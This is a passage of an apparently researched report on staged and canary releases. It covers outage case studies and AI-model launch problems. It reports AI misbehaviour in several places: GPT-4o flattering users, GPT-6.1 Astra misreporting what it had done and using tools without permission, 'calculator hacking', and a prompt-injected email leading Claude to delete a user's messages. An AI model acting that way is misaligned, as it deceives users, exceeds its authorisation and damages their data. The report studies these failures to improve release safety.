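| First wave | A Region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Second wave | A Region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Several Regions at once, in growing groups | 2 to 4 hours each |

The longest wait comes after the first wave, when the engineers know least about the new version. AWS picks a busy Region for the second wave because customers there will probably use every part of the new code. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region, including further waits within each wave.

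Software monitors a set of alarms during these rollouts, usually with nobody watching. If an alarm goes off, the software restores the old version, often before the engineer on call has started to respond. The first machine in each wave has separate alarms from the Region's. Rollouts don't start at night or at weekends, when people take longer to respond. For an urgent fix, AWS shortens the soak times but keeps the stages, and its most experienced engineers must review the change.

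### What a quiet canary proves

Suppose each use of the new version fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* uses go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a new version fails a fifth of its requests, as in Google's example, 14 requests are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If it fails only one request in 1,000, it takes about 3,000.

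The same formula shows how bad a version could still be after *n* uses without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate that would stay hidden only 5 per cent of the time. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if a canary release goes 3,000 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 uses are too few to show that.

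AWS combines its soak times with a minimum amount of use, for example at least 100 requests to one particular function. If all 100 requests succeed, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate. This test would reveal a function that had stopped working altogether, but it would miss a fault that affects one request in 1,000 about 90 per cent of the time.

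Both formulas depend on the number of uses, and neither includes time. For a fault that strikes at random, 12 quiet hours on an idle machine prove nothing, while ten minutes on a busy one might prove a lot. (Some faults, such as a program that slowly runs out of memory, do need the hours themselves.)

### A fault that strikes one user in 100,000

If a service with ten million daily users gives a new version to 1 per cent of them, the canary group has 100,000 people. If the version has a fault that affects one user in 100,000 on any given day, and only one in ten affected users reports it, the fault will affect about one person in the group each day and lead to about one report every ten days.

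The service therefore receives one report per million users per day. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of at least one report requires about three million user-days. A user-day is one person using the service for one day. The table shows how long each stage would need to reach that total by itself.

| Share with the new version | Chance of a report on the first day | Time for a 95 per cent chance of a report | The same, if software logs every failure |
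|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 30 days | 3 days |
| 5 per cent | 39 per cent | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 10 per cent | 63 per cent | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 25 per cent | 92 per cent | 29 hours | 3 hours |
| Everyone | Over 99 per cent | 7 hours | 43 minutes |

Evidence from one stage carries over to the next, so the team doesn't have to spend 30 days at 1 per cent. Five days at 1 per cent and five at 5 per cent also add up to three million user-days. If a team in a hurry spent only one day at 1 per cent and one at 10 per cent, it would have a one-in-three chance of receiving no reports and going on to release a version that harms 100 people a day.

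A single day without reports at the 1 per cent stage is even weaker evidence of safety. If none of the 100,000 users reports a fault, the upper bound on the reporting rate is about three in 100,000. Only one victim in ten reports the fault, so it could affect about 30 in 100,000 users, or 3,000 people a day after a full release.

The last column suggests that logging failures automatically is a better use of the team's effort than waiting longer. If the program logs every failure, the team learns as much in three days as it would from 30 days of user reports. This works for crashes, which software can recognise, but much less well for faults that only the user can recognise, such as a plausible but wrong answer.

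The calculation also assumes that each day brings new evidence, which may not be true if the same people stay in the canary. Suppose the fault affects only people with an unusual printer. A group of 100,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including someone with that printer, but only about a 10 per cent chance of including someone who would report the problem. If the group never changes, that chance is still about 10 per cent after a month. To raise it, the team would have to bring in new people by rotating or widening the group.

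Reports of a fault also have to stand out from those the team receives anyway. Suppose users of the old version already report the same symptom, for other reasons, at a rate of two per million per day. Over 30 days, a canary of 100,000 people would produce about nine reports with the faulty version and six with a harmless one. But a harmless version would produce nine or more about 15 per cent of the time by chance. To identify both faulty and harmless versions correctly 95 per cent of the time, the team would need about 27 million user-days, or nine months with a 1 per cent canary. Reports from Microsoft's testers who lost files in 2018 were similarly hard to pick out from the rest.

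As with malware downloads, releasing to a smaller group reduces the number of victims only after the first report. The number before it averages ten at every stage. If the team then takes a day to investigate and roll back, a 1 per cent canary adds one more victim, and a full release adds 100.

### How often canaries prevent incidents

Companies rarely publish what share of problems their canary releases catch. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. This is only a rough guide, because it is one company's estimate of its own practice and appears in a post about a release tool that Google helped to build.

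A quarter is believable, though. Google reports that new software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, but a canary could not prevent the minority that have other causes, such as failing hardware. Canaries will also miss some rare faults, as in the example above, and they cannot catch faults in changes that skip them, as happened in the three outages.

### Three updates that went to everyone at once

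The times in this table run from the release of the faulty file for CrowdStrike and from the first failures for the other two.

| Outage | What the company sent out | First response | Faulty update withdrawn, replaced or disabled | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A file specifying which activity to look for | No time given | 78 minutes | About 99 per cent of Windows sensors online after ten days |
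| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | Within 2 minutes | About 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes, and longer for some products |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized list of traits for detecting bots | 3 minutes | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It released the files that specified what Falcon should look for without these stages. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company relied instead on the March stress test, an automated validator and the success of earlier files of this type.

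None of these was good evidence. The validator had a bug of its own and overlooked the mismatch in the number of inputs. The earlier files had run on a huge number of machines, which makes the record look impressive, but the risk lay in what each new file contained. The relevant *n* was therefore the number of files, which was four. Four successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 53 per cent. (The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, so this comes from the exact formula.)

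A canary release would have caught the fault within minutes, because a machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a message between two programs, which happens constantly. A few hundred machines would have been plenty, provided that the monitoring counted machines that stopped responding as failures and somebody noticed, since a crashed machine cannot report its own crash.

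CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check it before reading the file. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, every new file is now also tested individually, and customers can choose when and where to install it. These changes complement the new canary and wider stages, because the tests can stop a known kind of fault before it crashes any customer's machine.

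The Google Cloud outage began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check and rolled out the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because the new code would run only after a particular kind of policy change. By 12 June, the code had been in place for up to two weeks, but the new check had not yet run.

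That day, a policy with accidental blank fields entered the database, and copies of it reached every Region within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere because it could not handle the blanks. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They also had a switch for turning off the new check, built as a precaution. But the fault had already spread worldwide before they detected it, so their quick response could not contain it.

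Recovery was slower in the largest regions. When the many copies of Service Control restarted there, they all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, so engineers had to restart them gradually. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page.

Google says that a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for a few internal projects first, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. This seems slightly too confident, because the new check would have worked if the internal projects had used only policies with every field filled in, and Google would then have turned the code on for customers. Google also plans to send out policy data in steps, with enough time between steps to spot problems, and this is the more reliable remedy. The first region to receive the blank fields would have crashed, and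 engineers could have stopped the data from reaching the others.

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot, based on a list of traits. A database query regenerates this list every few minutes for the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the November outage to a change in database permissions, which made the query return duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the list past that limit, and the software crashed.

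An automated test detected the problem after three minutes, but the engineers took more than two hours to settle on the cause, partly because of a staged rollout. Cloudflare was changing the permissions one part of the database at a time, and the query ran every five minutes on a part that might or might not have the change. It sometimes produced a good list and sometimes a bad one, and each list went to the entire network. The network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside servers, happened to go down too, which made an attack seem more likely.

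Cloudflare had staged the change across its database rather than its customers, so everyone had the same list at any given moment. Engineers could only compare the network with itself a few minutes earlier, the before-and-after comparison that Google warns against. If Cloudflare had sent each list to 1 per cent of its machines first, only those machines would have failed, and the cause would have been much easier to see.

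That canary would have missed the problem if it had run only on machines with the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and measured only errors. Cloudflare was moving customers from that version to a newer one, and only the newer one returned errors. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could have turned away real people.

Cloudflare finished a large programme of repairs in 2026. Its software now rejects a list it cannot read and keeps using the previous one. If there is none, it lets traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare also releases configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback. According to Cloudflare, the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

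### Do data and configuration usually skip the stages?

All three companies had released code in stages but let data skip those stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that new software had to pass several checks, starting with employees' traffic and then free customers', but that the company had "not applied that methodology to configuration changes".

Cloudflare had a second outage for the same reason on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were protecting customers from a newly announced vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Their first change, which let Cloudflare inspect larger requests, looked risky, and they rolled it out gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a second change. That change looked harmless, and it went to every server within seconds instead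 of in stages. It triggered a years-old bug, which affected 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes.

In these outages, old code failed when it processed new data. A staged rollout tests new code with the data that exists at the time, but later data can create a combination that nobody has tried. CrowdStrike's preliminary review correctly describes the July file as "not code or a kernel driver", but the file still needed as much testing as code because bad data can also crash a machine.

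Two other outages support the idea that configuration changes are risky, but the reports on them don't establish that either change skipped stages that code would have gone through. Google Cloud (2025) attributes a disruption of almost nine hours in May 2025 to a configuration change that switched off a feature flag by mistake. In February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models share caused errors for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) promised "mandatory validation checkpoints" afterward, which suggests that the checks had been optional or missing.

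In October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the service that directs traffic to Microsoft's own products and thousands of customers' websites, for nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025). Mishra, in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, explains that machines passed an early health check about six minutes into the rollout, before a delayed clean-up task ran and crashed them. Mishra's account is a personal blog post, but Microsoft's list of repairs is consistent with it. Microsoft added more stages with longer soak times, and it now makes machines finish processing a new configuration before the rollout continues. The second repair is probably more valuable, because it makes this kind of crash happen during the soak time instead of relying on a longer wait to catch it.

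Gradual change can also go wrong if nobody checks the results between steps. In February 2026, Cloudflare automated the removal of internet addresses that customers had brought to its network and no longer wanted there. Because of a bug, the new task started removing all customer-brought addresses, including those still in use. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in less than two and a half hours. The slow pace left three quarters of the blocks in place, but it was a side effect of how the task worked, whereas a staged rollout would have paused after the first few dozen blocks.

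Stopping the task, which was part of Cloudflare's programme to make changes safer, did not repair the damage. Many customers could restore their own addresses from Cloudflare's website, but the task had also deleted the settings that connected about 300 blocks of addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers restored the last of these blocks more than four hours after stopping the task.

Famous outages are a biased sample for testing the pattern. Few people hear about a bad update that a canary stops at 1 per cent of users, so the famous outages will mostly involve updates that had no canary or got past one. We cannot conclude from them that a configuration change is more likely to be faulty than a code change, but they do show that a faulty change can take down a whole network in seconds when it skips the staged rollout.

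Data does not have to be exempt from staged rollout. By 2020, AWS was putting configuration through the same kinds of stages as code, reasoning that a bad setting can do as much harm. Changing over is slow for companies that did not start that way. After Cloudflare's December outage, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* predicted that staging all of Cloudflare's global configuration could take months, and the company's whole repair programme took more than half a year.

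Companies have good reasons to send out data quickly. CrowdStrike's files help it spot new methods of attack, and Cloudflare's bot detector has to keep up with people trying to evade it. Customers also expect a new security rule to take effect within seconds. A 12-hour soak time would make some of these updates useless.

But a canary for such an update can be very short. The faulty CrowdStrike file and Cloudflare's oversized list both crashed the machines that used them almost immediately, so a few minutes on a small share of machines would have exposed either one. Even a list that changes every five minutes could run on 1 per cent of the network for the first minute. Cloudflare concedes that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". On the day of its December outage, the urgent change was the protection against the React vulnerability, which was going out gradually,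 and turning off the testing tool could have waited.

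## What have staged releases and delays caught in AI models?

In the cases developers have described publicly, waiting alone has revealed very few faults in AI models. Small trials and weeks of use by staff missed several changes that users complained about soon after release. Microsoft and OpenAI each stopped a product before it reached the public, but an outside critic exposed one fault and the developer's own tests found the other. Developers rarely write about faults that small trials catch, so the public record probably makes staged releases look less useful than they are.

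### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news stories, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

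OpenAI at first withheld the full model and adopted the idea of a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. Between stages, it had months to look for misuse of the smaller versions while selected research institutions studied the full one. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

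By November 2019, OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing and that somebody could fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) for misuse, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). It had seen no strong evidence that anybody was misusing it. Larger language models had come out since August, which left less reason to hold GPT-2 back, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

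OpenAI learned something about GPT-2 during the nine months, but this did not change what the company did. The staged release was also a weak test of the full model, because each stage gave everyone a larger model, whereas AWS's staged rollouts give the same version to more and more customers. Watching how people used the 774-million-parameter version could not expose a problem that only the 1.5-billion-parameter version had. The research partners could have found such a problem, so their access was probably more informative than the public stages. OpenAI also could not reverse a stage, because it had published the weights.

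### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

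The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company monitored users' feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognize the problem and about five to remove the new version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

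Before rolling out the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Only the staff who tried the model by hand had doubts, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

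The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same signal that OpenAI had just trained the model to raise. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made the model more agreeable. In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the model by the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people used it.

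OpenAI responded mostly by changing what it measures and who can stop a launch. It added sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would try a version and give direct feedback. This is a better use of a small group than the A/B test was, because volunteers who know the model is new can write that it has become sycophantic, which a thumbs-up button can't record.

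### Worse answers from Claude in 2025

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude, which made some of its answers worse between early August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted some of the output. A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

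The routing error lasted longest. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), it affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and a growing share from 29 August. It affected 16 per cent of those requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and had fixed the error by 4 September. It said detailed reports from users had helped it find the bugs.

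Between 5 and 29 August, the routing error was in effect an accidental canary release, because it reached only a small share of requests. That is when a developer would want to discover an error. But nobody knew there were two groups to compare, so the 24 days passed without a warning and the error then spread.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed the drop in quality. One reason, according to the company's postmortem as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model can make an error halfway through a test question, correct it and still get full marks, while a user sees a confused answer. Because Anthropic's privacy rules limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, engineers often could not look at the bad answers. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the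 complaints did not point to a single cause.

A longer hold on new Claude models would not have caught these faults, because they entered through the servers while the models were already in use. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and intends users to get equally good answers from all of them, so it might have caught the faults by sending the same questions to each and comparing the answers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and observed that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. Either kind of check could have run in minutes.

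### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. It restored the higher default on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

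On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to save money and time when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step of that session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

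On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The instruction made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that users had left idle and then resumed. Many staff were also using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. After Anthropic began investigating, it took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Outsiders had one advantage, since they could examine records of their own work. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found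 that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first.

The instruction about length is the best evidence here on whether time or testing matters more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop. More weeks with the original evaluations would probably still have shown no decline.

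Detecting such a small drop requires a large test. If a model completes 70 per cent of tasks before a change and 67 per cent after it, engineers need almost 4,000 separate tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They need fewer if they run the same tasks on both versions. Staff probably wouldn't notice the drop during their normal work.

Anthropic now plans soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader evaluations for any change that might make Claude less capable, and it wants more of its staff to use the public build. A gradual rollout would probably have helped most with the bug of 26 March. Besides making Claude forgetful, the bug stopped the program from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected. Software can measure that reuse without evaluating Claude's answers, so engineers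 comparing resumed sessions in the old and new versions would probably have noticed the difference quickly.

### Why small trials miss bad judgement

The dashboard for a chatbot's canary release may show how often users approve of its answers, along with speed, errors and cost. The faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code were faults of judgement, and they would have improved some of these measurements. Claude Code's lower reasoning setting made it faster, and its word limit made its output shorter and so cheaper to produce. The GPT-4o update pleased the people who tried it.

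Collecting more ratings in a longer trial reduces random error, but it doesn't show whether a new version is good for users. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the old version's answers and 82 per cent of the new one's, because the new one flatters them. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the difference could easily be chance. With 100,000 it almost certainly isn't, and the developer can be confident that users prefer the new version, but not that it is good for them. In the GPT-4o case, a longer trial might have made the launch look even better justified.

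The ratings may also miss harm that appears only after weeks of flattering replies, since a single one is pleasant. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it focused on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial of several weeks could in principle reveal such harm, but only if someone followed the same users and asked how they were doing.

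Complaints in users' own words are more informative than ratings, but when Anthropic began investigating such complaints in early March 2026, it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. Ordinary users also have no old version to compare with, and may blame poor results on the task.

A developer can get around much of this by having people, or another AI model, read a sample of answers from both versions and count how often a defined fault appears. GPT-4o's sycophancy was common, so a few thousand pairs of answers would probably have revealed it. Thinking of the fault beforehand is the difficult part. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and discouraged it in its written principles for model behaviour, but had no test for it that a new version had to pass.

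### Two products stopped before release

Recall is a Windows feature that takes pictures of the user's screen every few seconds and uses AI to make them searchable. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to launch it on 18 June with a new line of laptops. Within two weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined an early build and showed that Recall stored the text from these pictures in an ordinary database. Malware on the same machine could copy the database and get a record of almost everything the user had done.

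On 7 June, Microsoft promised to encrypt the database better and to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. A week later it postponed the launch. Volunteer testers received a redesigned version in November, and the general release followed in April 2025, about ten months late. By then, users had to confirm their identity with Windows's sign-in system to open Recall, and they could uninstall it.

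This delay clearly made the product safer. Critics found the fault by reading a description of the feature and examining a copy, which took neither ten months nor millions of users. They could do this only because Microsoft announced Recall some weeks before the launch. Microsoft needed the ten months to rebuild the feature, and it moved the date more than once as the work went on, so the length of the wait depended largely on the progress of the repair.

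OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model had reached internal testing and was days or weeks from launch. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it had regressed in other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

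OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and timing mattered only because OpenAI ran them before the launch date. Delay alone does not change a trained model, so holding Astra until December would have meant releasing the same model. OpenAI therefore dropped it and turned to making its next models safer.

A bad test result also has to have consequences. When GPT-4o went wrong in 2025, OpenAI was using its evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches, so the same result might not have stopped a model then. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from use inside the company. (Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.)

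Nobody can say how much harm the cancellation prevented, because a developer can't observe how often a fault occurs in real use if it never releases the model. If OpenAI's tests were too strict, its customers lost a more capable model for little benefit, and neither they nor OpenAI could easily find out.

### Testing on real conversations without users

In a shadow run, a service sends each request to both the old version and the new one. The user sees only the old version's answer, and engineers store the new version's answer for comparison. The team can therefore continue the run for as long as it likes without a bad reply from the new version harming a user.

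It works less well for a long conversation. The user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so the new version is never tested on a conversation shaped by its own answers. If the model can use tools, both versions may also send an email that the user asked for, and the recipient would get it twice.

OpenAI has tried a similar method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model then graded them for 20 known kinds, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing prohibited sexual content. The researchers used the share of replies with each fault as their forecast for the new model.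 After the release, they applied the same graders to real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They analyzed the earlier models retrospectively.

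OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model actually misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the same 13.

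The results are less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. This is largely because many of the rates hardly changed. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This still favours replay, since large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, so they can't use replay for those and the previous model's rates for the rest.

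The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. This error, like most of the large ones, seems to have come mainly from differences between the replay system and the one that serves ChatGPT. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Anthropic had a similar problem earlier, when its staff tested a build of Claude Code that customers didn't have.

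Detecting calculator hacking is also the method's main success so far. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later ran their audit on replayed conversations and found that it would have caught the problem before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common fault that they already knew about.

Replay is unlikely to find very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs in one conversation in ten million has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, that fault would have occurred about 50 times a week.

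Old conversations are also a poor guide to new features, since nobody has yet asked for something the old model couldn't do. The researchers replay only one reply at a time. They found no meaningful improvement from simulating several, but they could still miss a fault that builds up over a long relationship with a user.

Models can rarely tell this method from real use, which is an advantage over most written tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, against 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of tools, so that the unreleased model could not damage a live system. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

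Outside examiners don't have ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, so outsiders can do useful work during a hold before release.

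Replay would probably have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was common and visible in single replies, if the audit had treated flattery as a fault. It would have found Claude's 2025 problems only if the replayed conversations had passed through the same servers and chips as customers' requests. Where replay works, a developer can collect the equivalent of days of use as fast as its computers allow, before any user depends on the new model.

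### Would a longer wait have helped?

The last column of this table is this report's judgement about each case, not something the developers reported. Where a developer did not say when it recognised a fault, the table gives the time until the developer reversed the change.

| Case | Stage reached | Time to detection | Would a longer wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full publication, after three smaller versions | No fault that changed the plan | Probably not, since larger models were already available |
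| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | All ChatGPT users, after a small A/B test | About 3 days | Not with the same measures, though volunteers' written feedback might have revealed it |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Live service, at first for a small share of requests | About 4 weeks | No, because it arose after the model's release |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, March 2026 | All users on the default setting | Complaints came soon, reversal after 34 days | A small trial might have shown that users disliked the trade |
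| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Public release | Fixed after 15 days | Yes, if engineers had compared resumed sessions in a small trial |
| Claude Code, word limits, April 2026 | Public release, after weeks of internal testing | Reversed after 4 days | No, it needed a broader test |
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Announced, with early builds in circulation | Under 2 weeks from the announcement | The delay did help, by giving Microsoft time to redesign it |
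| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal testing | Before release | No, the tests had already found the faults |

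## How are new agent abilities phased in, and what has gone wrong?

Developers phase in an agent's abilities by limiting who can use them, what the agent can access, and which actions need a person's approval. In two well-documented cases where an agent caused damage, it had access to much more than its task required. Narrower permissions would have prevented the harm, but a later release probably would not have.

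### Why withdrawing a bad agent is not enough

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, the flattery stopped. But restoring an agent's previous version does not recover a database the agent deleted, reverse a payment or unsend an email. This also makes small trials riskier for agents than for chatbots, because the first users of a faulty agent could lose a company's records, rather than just getting some bad answers, as chatbot users usually do.

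Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several ways an agent can do damage. It may understand the task but go further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it found. It may misjudge what an action affects, for example by mistaking a shared database for a private test copy. An attacker may also hide instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

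As in any staged rollout, releasing an agent to fewer people reduces how many it can harm. Restricting what it can access reduces how much each person can lose. Requiring approval for an action lets the user stop a mistake before it happens, if they read the request. A developer can relax these limits at different times, so an agent might have millions of users and still be unable to spend money.

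### Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 users to every paid plan

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click links and fill in forms. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of sites people visit or the attacks they encounter. In one internal test, Claude read an email posing as a security notice that asked for messages to be deleted, and it deleted the user's emails without checking first.

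The table shows how often prompt injection worked in Anthropic's tests at each stage.

| Stage | Who could use the extension | Attacks in the test | Success rate with earlier protection | Success rate with new protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6 per cent, with no safeguards | 11.2 per cent |
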